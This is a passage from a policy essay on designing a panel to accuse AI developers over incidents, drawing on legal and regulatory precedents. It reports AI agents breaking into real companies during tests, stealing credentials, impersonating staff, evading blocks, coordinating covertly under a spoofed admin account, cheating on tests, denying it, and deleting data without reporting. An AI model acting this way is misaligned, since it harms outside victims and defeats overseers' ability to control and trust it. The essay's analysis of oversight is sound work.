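Early explanations also tend to depend on information from the accused company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identified signs of "goal misgeneralization", meaning that a model pursues something it learned in training where it should not. Its evidence came from OpenAI's own description, before the outside researchers had reported. The diagnosis may be right, but a panel could not safely base an accusation on it.

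### Anthropic and its contractor

Two days after the full outline of the Hugging Face case became public, Anthropic began to search its own tests for similar behaviour. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A contractor, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking into a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did.

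In the case with the worst effects, the invented company's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then stole and used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

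Anthropic used the language of no-blame investigation. It planned to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which was generous to Irregular but did not explain who had been responsible for what. It attributed the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a "misconfiguration" that neither company had noticed. These are different problems, so a panel would want to know what each company had told the other, who had set up the misconfigured machines, and who should have checked them.

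Others soon simplified the story. On 8 August, Freedman and Hadfield wrote in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that a contractor had accidentally connected the test to the internet. They were arguing for independent oversight of AI companies, not defending Anthropic, but their one-line summary attributed the incident entirely to the contractor, Irregular.

Anthropic's own explanation moved the other way. In July it blamed the test setup more than the models' behaviour, considering the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. It also mentioned a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. An accidental connection could not explain that incident, because the testers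 had given the model internet access on purpose.

In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck, because that model kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

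The September assessment also added events missing from the July account. It reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it described a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic found this incident while assembling transcripts for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

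Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gave a different account, attributing the matching name to "human oversight" and describing unintended internet access as the main problem. It said the real company lacked several common security measures, so most frontier models could easily have attacked it, and concluded that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. The remark about security may be accurate and useful to other companies, but coming from the contractor that built the test, it also shifts some of the blame to the victim. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Irregular's spokesperson denied that there had been "a sophisticated cyber action", which fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went.

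An accusation based on Anthropic's July explanation would have needed rewriting by September. A narrower accusation would still have been valid: Anthropic should explain how it checked that models running without their usual safeguards could not reach outsiders. Irregular could face a separate accusation if its contract made it responsible for isolating the test. The panel should ask for that contract before accusing either company.

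Two companies can each have their own duty to answer for, so if both failed to check the same connection, one company's failure would not excuse the other's. The panel would therefore not have to divide the responsibility, with 70 per cent for Anthropic and 30 for Irregular, as courts in many American states ask juries to do when they award damages.

Google's case shows why the panel should not let a company's view of the cause decide whether an incident counts. Irregular also ran the test in which Gemini hacked three companies by guessing their login details. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google called this "mistaken identity" and did not disclose it because it saw no misalignment. Google may be right about the cause, since Gemini reportedly stopped each time, but Gemini still got into three companies' websites.

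### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave a group of agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to questions that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research institute Epoch AI. Trajectory told the agents never to stop or give up.

About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for passwords and test records, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026). Epoch AI noticed and set up a "hotline" for the agents to message its staff. Over the next three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages, posing in some as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory told Epoch AI the next morning that the agents were its own, and the two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy, looked up the real site's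 address and went back to it. Trajectory and Epoch AI blocked one route after another, but agents found a second address and then a third-party service that fetched web pages for them. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* says testing ended on 2 November.

Both organisations published accounts on 13 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three separate events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Trajectory described its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Neely, a business adviser, thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

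Separate accounts have an advantage over a joint statement. Epoch AI could see what reached its website, and Trajectory could see what its agents had been told to do. If they had negotiated a single text, each might have left out an awkward detail to satisfy the other.

A panel would still have to combine the accounts carefully. The number of requests, 36,411, sounds enormous but partly reflects how Epoch AI chose to respond, because the agents sent them to an interface its staff had prepared. Press reports named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the model, but GeekWeek noted that Epoch AI had not independently verified this, so the record should attribute the identification to Trajectory. It should also state that Google did not run the test, because a headline about a Google model out of control leaves that unclear.

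The agents' willingness to attack a real website is a matter for whoever trained the model, while the instruction never to give up and the missing supervision are matters for Trajectory. A statement of the incident's causes would have to include all three, and each reader would probably treat one of them as the main cause.

The accusation is easier, because the panel would need only a duty that existed at the time. The panel couldn't use the standards Epoch AI has since proposed, under which testers should obtain informed consent, monitor their tests actively and report fully afterwards. But the two organisations had agreed after the first event to stop testing on the real website, so when agents returned to it, the panel could reasonably ask Trajectory why the new setup still let them through. Trajectory might have a good answer, since it had taken precautions that the agents worked around.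 An adjudicator could decide whether those precautions were enough.

### Singapore's proposal for shared reports

On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then exchange it securely and see what difficulties came up before building anything larger (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

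Wong took aviation as his model and wanted to include near misses. Sharing reports of near misses would have helped a TWA pilot in 1974. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. Many of those failures fall outside existing reporting rules.

The pilot would not accuse anyone, which should make countries and companies more willing to join. It could give an AI panel useful background, such as whether agents had escaped from tests in the same way in other countries. It would probably not give the panel evidence against a particular company, and it should not do so if participants shared the information on the understanding that it was for learning.

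It would be better to classify incidents by what happened, such as unauthorised access to an outsider's system, and to leave the cause blank until somebody has investigated it. If countries had to file each incident under a cause, Google might have entered its case as mistaken identity, and Anthropic would have had to move its cases to another category within two months.

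## When competitors inform on, judge or profit from one another

Most of the people who could tell from an AI company's logs whether it had been careless are employed by that company or one of its competitors. Engineers from a competitor might sit on the panel or send it reports, and the competitor's sales staff could quote the panel's accusations to customers. In the 1970s, a boiler-parts manufacturer did all of this through an American engineering society.

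### A letter about a boiler part

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the US market for these cutoffs for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel's cutoff waited briefly before acting, so that bubbling water would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

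The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers, and volunteers from industry do much of the work. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes a meeting between John James, some of his colleagues and T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive who chaired the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code for heating boilers. James was the subcommittee's vice chairman and also a vice president of McDonnell & Miller. The conglomerate ITT controlled Hardin's employer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

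James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it so that the answer would be no, and another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee, so he answered a question he had helped write. Because he treated his reply as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

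The answer was that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This was bad engineering, since mounting the device a little higher would solve the problem. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee discussed the complaint, James had become its chairman. ASME wrote to Hydrolevel in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. In 1974, after the Wall Street Journal ran the story, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and decided that all its officials had acted properly. James's role became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.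 Hydrolevel sued, then sold everything it owned, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value.

### Why the engineers' society was liable

ASME had gained nothing from the scheme, and argued that it should not have to pay for what volunteers did for their own employers unless it had approved their actions. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Hardin had apparent authority, meaning that ASME had put him in a position where outsiders would reasonably take his word for ASME's, and his letter hurt Hydrolevel only because customers trusted ASME.

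Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for what it had approved, it would be safest knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. Making it liable for anything they did in its name would lead it to supervise them, which nobody else was in a position to do.

Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one dishonest answer might now ruin the organization. The companies that had benefited had settled for a total of $800,000, while a trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million. An appeals court had already found that sum excessive, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million. Powell was right that the payments were strangely divided. But his claim that societies like ASME could not protect themselves looks weak, because ASME had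 already started publishing all its written interpretations of the code. Checking them for publication turned up a few that needed correcting.

The Court noted that it was not dealing with an interpretation made in good faith and reasonably supported by safety concerns. An AI panel that made an honest mistake would therefore be in a much better position under antitrust law than ASME was, though defamation is a separate risk. It would still need the precautions that ASME lacked. Nobody who helped prepare a report should handle it, and no member should be able to send out even an informal opinion alone. If a company complains about a decision, the complaint should be heard by people who did not make that decision.

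In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products, and linked this to its share of more than 70 per cent of the market. An AI company that offered to lend the panel its best engineer free of charge might also expect to gain commercially from that engineer's influence.

Competitors have also packed a vote. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the main organiser could be sued under antitrust law. The simplest defence for an AI panel is not to sell membership.

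### Google, Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government got into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had set up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, investigated the breach. Its chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that half its members were the federal government's leading cybersecurity officials. The rest came from outside government, including the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing.

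Adkins stepped aside from the Microsoft review. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another competitor of Microsoft in security software, but left it in 2020. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later told Congress that he accepted responsibility for every problem the board had found but thought it was a mistake to put people from competing companies on such a board.

Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the board's main findings. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. This comparison made the criticism much more convincing, because Microsoft could not reply that everyone did the same. But much of the information about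 those controls had to come from Microsoft's competitors, who had a strong incentive to describe their own security favourably.

In May 2024 Google cited the report in a campaign to persuade Microsoft's customers to switch to its own office software, with discounts for those who did. Adkins's recusal had kept a Google employee out of the decision, but Google could still profit from the report. Silvers was relaxed about how other cloud companies used the board's work, telling Lawfare that it was "a fabulous impact" if they were responding by improving their security. Better security would be a good result, but a company can use the report in its advertising without improving its own security.

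The wording of an accusation could reduce the problem. A competitor could easily use the word "inadequate" in its marketing, but a statement that Microsoft should explain how it lost control of a key would be harder to use. The panel could also ask companies that sign up to its rules not to quote an accusation in advertising before the adjudicator has ruled. It would need legal advice first, because agreements between competitors to limit their advertising can raise antitrust problems.

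On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including those of the board, which was then investigating a Chinese hack of American phone companies. An AI panel that depended on one department's support could end as quickly, and a company under investigation would have good reason to lobby for that.

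### Reports from competitors

A panel that refused to hear from competitors would lose some of its best evidence. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. From 26 May some of the agents made edits from an account that imitated an administrator's username, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. Few people who maintain an old wiki would guess what was going on. An engineer at Anthropic or Google might recognise it within minutes, but might also be too eager to report a competitor.

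The panel should accept reports from competitors but require the reporting company to disclose its interests, including whether it is competing with the accused for a contract, owns shares in it or is about to launch a similar product. The reporting company should also hand over everything it has about the incident, including evidence that helps the accused, and say whether its own systems have had the same failure. Employees who report their own company need confidentiality, but a company reporting a competitor usually does not.

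Before accusing a company, the panel would need support for a competitor's claim from the company's own records or from someone with nothing to gain. A second competitor with the same motive would not qualify.

A company that knowingly lies to the panel should face a penalty. Even a private panel could write a fine into its contracts and publish what the company did. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty. Otherwise, companies would report only what they could prove, and the panel exists partly to investigate things that nobody outside the accused company can prove.

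Penalties for lying would not have caught McDonnell & Miller, because its letter only asked a question, but a rule requiring it to disclose its interests might have. If the company had disclosed that James and Hardin had helped write the letter, and that it had just lost a customer to a product with a time delay, ASME's staff would have had an obvious reason to send the letter to someone other than Hardin.

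### Why the companies that look hardest appear worst

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, recorded what each major AI company published about incidents. It listed eight OpenAI reports since February 2024 on misuse of its systems, and described Anthropic as a regular publisher of such reports. It found none from Meta about frontier models, and no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents with other companies. Anyone who judged developers by the number of incidents they published would have concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were the most dangerous and xAI one of the safest.

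Suppose two companies each have 40 escapes by their agents in a year. The first searches its logs thoroughly, finds 30 and reports them all. The second hardly looks, finds 8 and reports 2. The public sees fifteen times as many incidents at the first company, although agents escaped equally often at both. If the second company became as thorough and honest as the first, its count would rise from 2 to 30, and a journalist could reasonably think that something had gone badly wrong.

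OpenAI experienced a mild version of this in September 2026, when it announced its procedure for reporting incidents and disclosed six more. The headline on Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, called the six incidents "worrying".

The usual remedy is to report incidents as a rate. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is more informative than the count alone, but it may use the wrong denominator. Models can attack outsiders only if they can reach them, so the fairest denominator would be the number of runs with a working internet connection, which may be much smaller. A company could also lower its rate by adding thousands of harmless runs. The panel would therefore have to decide what to count before asking companies for numbers.

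The panel would also have to define an incident the same way for every developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that if definitions are vague, each company will interpret them differently and nobody will be able to compare the results. The forum wants narrow definitions, which would also spare its members a lot of reporting, but it is right that vague ones would prevent comparison.

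A panel should never treat the number of incidents a company has disclosed as evidence against it. When it investigates one developer, it could ask every developer the same question, covering the same period and using the same search method. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it could have asked every frontier developer to search its security tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic ran such a search without being asked. With everyone's answers, the panel could explain why it had accused only OpenAI, or it might find that it should accuse several companies.

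### Giving every model the same test

If an outside body runs the same test on competing developers' models, no developer has to disclose its own problems. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If just one developer had disclosed that its model cheated, readers would probably have blamed that developer's methods, but testing all five models showed that the problem was widespread.

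On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared storage system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

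| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that would have ranked as the most dangerous by number of published reports. The two measures do not contradict each other, because they cover different things a year apart, but a panel that relied on the report count would have looked for this kind of behaviour at the wrong companies.

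Small differences in the table mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is close to the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads.

Gray Swan has commercial interests of its own. It sells private tests to AI developers and is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. However, it funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It does not seem to have favored Nvidia, since one of Nvidia's models did extremely badly on prompt injection. Gray Swan publishes every result but keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This is sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check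 whether a scenario was fair to a particular model.

A test like this could help the panel decide where to look. It could not support an accusation on its own, because it measures what a model does in Gray Swan's scenarios, not whether the model's developer ignored a warning or left a connection open.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that reports a competitor on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little antitrust risk. The risk is greater when several companies decide together whom to report, or promise not to do business with anyone the panel accuses.

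AI companies already exchange some safety information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, who now include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as theft or tampering, and dangerous capabilities. The forum designed the agreement to comply with antitrust law. Members may use what they learn only for a fixed list of safety purposes, such as improving their monitoring. The list does not include accusing a competitor, and it should not, for the same reason that the panel should not use confidential near-miss reports.

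A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 has made any discussion among these companies more awkward. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs, four people who pay for AI subscriptions, allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed coordination in an essay on 12 September, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it the same day. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. They argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

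The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that any effect on products has not yet appeared, and the court has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. Whatever the court decides, the suit shows the risk of putting competitors' employees on the panel. If panel members from Google and Meta discussed whether OpenAI ought to have paused a test, they would be having roughly the kind of conversation the plaintiffs object to.

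The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption, but their lead lawyer objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

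Amodei's caution makes sense for talks about slowing down, which would directly affect what customers can buy. An accusing panel has less need for an antitrust exemption if its staff deal with each company separately, show no company another's report, and keep prices, release dates and research plans out of every meeting. If Congress wanted to remove the remaining doubt, it could copy a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The law expressly excluded price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges about future competitive plans.

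It would also help if the panel were a public body. American courts generally protect companies that ask the government to act against a competitor, even for selfish reasons, unless the request is a sham. They did not protect the steel conduit makers, who had packed a private association. But a public body controlled by competitors can still be subject to antitrust law. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because no state official had actively supervised it.

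### Who should sit on the panel

The Cyber Safety Review Board could manage its conflicts by asking individual members to step aside, but this would not work for AI. If a panel of nine included one employee each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all six would have to step aside from a report about Anthropic, since each works for the accused or for one of its competitors. Google and Amazon have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The remaining three members would decide the case. It would be simpler to exclude current employees of AI companies from the start.

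That leaves ordinary citizens, outside experts and public officials.

| Members | Independence | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens chosen at random | Companies cannot court them in advance, and few have more at stake than a pension fund | They need somebody to explain the logs |
| Experts who rotate | Many have friends, shares or future jobs at AI companies | They can question engineers and notice missing evidence |
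| Government officials | They have no commercial stake, but politicians can dismiss them and their departments buy AI | It varies, though they can call on government specialists |

Random selection gives the best protection against competitors, because McDonnell & Miller could not have planned for years around a seat filled at random. But randomly chosen citizens would depend on the panel's staff even more than grand jurors depend on prosecutors. Most people know roughly what a burglary is, but few could tell whether a summary of an AI agent's transcript had left out the important part.

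Officials have conflicts of interest that are easy to overlook. When the Cyber Safety Review Board judged a breach of Microsoft's email service, its federal members worked for a government whose email the hackers had read and which was also one of Microsoft's largest customers. An AI company might fairly worry that officials in a similar position would be too angry, or too dependent on its product, to be impartial.

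A mixture seems better than any one group. The panel could keep a list of perhaps sixty specialists, check their interests every year, and draw three by lot for each case to sit with two randomly chosen citizens. An accusation should need four of the five votes when the company may never get a hearing, so the specialists would have to persuade at least one citizen. Where three votes were enough, the panel could require that one of them be a citizen's.

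The specialists would have to sell any shares in AI companies and agree that for, say, two years after accusing a company they would not work for its competitors. Both conditions could be expensive. A former OpenAI researcher might own shares worth many times what the panel could pay, and two years is a long time to be out of the industry. So the panel would probably have to recruit largely from universities and neighbouring fields such as computer security, and spend time teaching its members how frontier developers run their tests.

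## Who answers, who decides and what is published after an accusation

When the five panel members vote to accuse a company, the accusation should not be published immediately. The company may know something that changes the case, and only some of the people who read the accusation would see a later correction. American laws on grand jury reports already address this problem, because officials criticised by grand jurors get no trial either. The panel could copy much of its procedure from those laws.

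### Five weeks from the first vote to publication

The first vote would be provisional. The panel would then send the company a draft and follow a schedule like this one.

| Day | Step | Where the safeguard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the draft accusation and the evidence | New York, where officials can normally read the grand jury's minutes before they answer |
| 21 | The company's reply and corrections are due | The federal law on special grand juries, which gives officials 20 days |
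| 28 | The panel votes again and drops, narrows or confirms the accusation | None of the grand jury laws |
| 35 | A retired judge has checked the evidence, and the accusation stays sealed until then | New York and federal law, which both require a judge's approval and a period under seal |
| 35 | The panel publishes the accusation with the company's reply attached, and sends the full file to an adjudicator | New York, which prints the official's reply as an appendix and lets reports recommend discipline |
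| After the adjudicator's decision | The panel adds the result to the accusation or withdraws it | None of the grand jury laws |

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which governs how the Commission may fine AI companies, also sets a minimum of 21 days. An earlier draft set it at 14, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Three weeks seems enough for a company that has already investigated its own incident.

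The panel's judge should apply New York's standard (more likely true than not) only if the company may never get a hearing. Otherwise, the judge just has to check that the evidence exists and connects the company to the incident.

Confidential evidence was a problem in New York, where a judge has to reject a report if the official cannot see the minutes. The EU handles it better by letting a company that faces a fine name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the Commission's file without redactions. These advisers may not show the confidential parts to their client. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would hurt whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's advisers could check evidence containing Google's trade secrets without revealing them to OpenAI.

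On this schedule, a panel could have sent OpenAI a draft on 27 August 2026, the day after the two investigations of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and published on 1 October, more than six weeks before California sued. Five weeks is too long to wait if agents are still attacking somebody, so the panel should warn potential victims and the adjudicator at once and apply the schedule only to the public accusation.

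If the company's reply persuades the panel to drop the case, the panel should say nothing publicly unless the company asks it to or the story has leaked. It should reopen a dropped case only if it has new evidence or finds that the company misled it. Otherwise it could keep holding votes until one favored an accusation, as the prosecutors in the Broadview case did with their grand juries.

If an adjudicator finds the accusation wrong or unproven, the panel should mark the original page as withdrawn, in the headline, and notify everyone to whom it sent the accusation. Deleting the page would be worse for the company, because copies would survive elsewhere without the correction. If an adjudicator declines to take the case, perhaps for lack of staff, the company has not been cleared, and the panel should note on the page that no one has decided the case. If that is still true after two years,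 the panel should vote again on whether to keep the accusation up.

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's scientific panel is the nearest thing to an accusing panel in AI law. Its 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026, can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the experts can issue an alert when they have reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, which carries the strictest duties. They must explain their reasons and describe the facts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, as medieval jurors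 did with a presentment. Issuing the alert requires a simple majority of members, currently 31 of 60.

If the experts need a developer's documents first, a third of the members can ask the Commission to request them, but the AI Office may refuse. The experts therefore depend on the Office for evidence, much as grand jurors depend on a prosecutor.

The Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it, and it can demand information from the developer. The European Commission's *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages describe stronger options, which include testing the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and asking the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalls when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU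 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised that possibility over specific incidents.

The two-week deadline is the part most worth copying. The Office can pause it by asking for more information, but it cannot simply ignore an alert.

The experts can issue an alert before anyone hears from the developer. This is defensible because the alert goes to an office, not the newspapers, and the developer can respond later. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that the Act borrows the developer's procedural rights from an older regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, authorities must give reasons for a decision and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before making it.

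Accusing and judging are less clearly separated. If the Office acts on an alert, three of the experts advise the Commission on what to do, and the Commission can hire others to test the model. The regulation doesn't exclude experts who voted for the alert from either role. English defendants won the right to object to jurors who had accused them in 1352, and AI developers could reasonably ask for the same right.

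Some of the experts have already taken a position on the break-in. The European Commission's list of members includes Adam Gleave, who signed the July letter, announced by MacKenzie, that urged the Trump administration to investigate OpenAI. Maarten Herbosch, another member, co-wrote the Bastians and Herbosch article arguing that the incident was reportable. Hjalmar Wijk investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. They have done nothing improper, and their knowledge would be valuable, but OpenAI could fairly ask them to leave an alert about the break-in to their colleagues. The regulation seems to require 31 votes no matter how many members step aside.

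By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. An unpublished one could exist, since the regulation's list of documents to publish does not name alerts. But the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the experts' work up to 23 November, credits them only with contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month.

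The Commission had planned to rely much more on the experts' alerts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, explained that alerts would let the AI Office assess models between August 2025 and August 2026, before it gained full powers of investigation. The experts took up their posts ten months into that period. The Office can now investigate without an alert, so the experts' main contribution may be to insist on an investigation that the Office would prefer to avoid.

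An alert would only partly suit the Hugging Face case, because an alert concerns a risk from a model, while the most serious suspicion about OpenAI is that its managers resumed testing after a warning. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) also report uncertainty about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. One of the two OpenAI models had not been released.

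Even where the law is clear, the Commission has to use it. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urges EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

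### Who could decide a case in the United States

No American body has the AI Office's combination of powers over frontier models. The panel would have to choose one of the following to decide the case or bring it before an adjudicator.

| Body | What it can do | Knowledge of frontier AI | Cases it would struggle with |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Demand documents and sue | Varies, and most offices have few specialists | Escapes that broke no state law and misled nobody |
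| Federal Trade Commission | Order companies to stop unfair or deceptive practices | Long experience of data security, less of AI agents | Near misses, because an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury |
| Federal prosecutors | Bring criminal charges | They can call on FBI specialists | Break-ins that no human intended |
| NIST | Test models and write guidance | High | All of them, since it cannot penalise anyone |
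| Civil courts | Award damages and order changes | Judges rely mostly on experts hired by the two sides | Incidents without an injured person or company willing to sue |

State attorneys general have been the most active. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 of them, all Republicans, had begun an inquiry into the break-in. California's attorney general, a Democrat, sued in November. Interest from both Republicans and Democrats makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the matter as partisan. But attorneys general are also accusers, so a judge must decide the case, and that judge may never have seen an agent's transcript.

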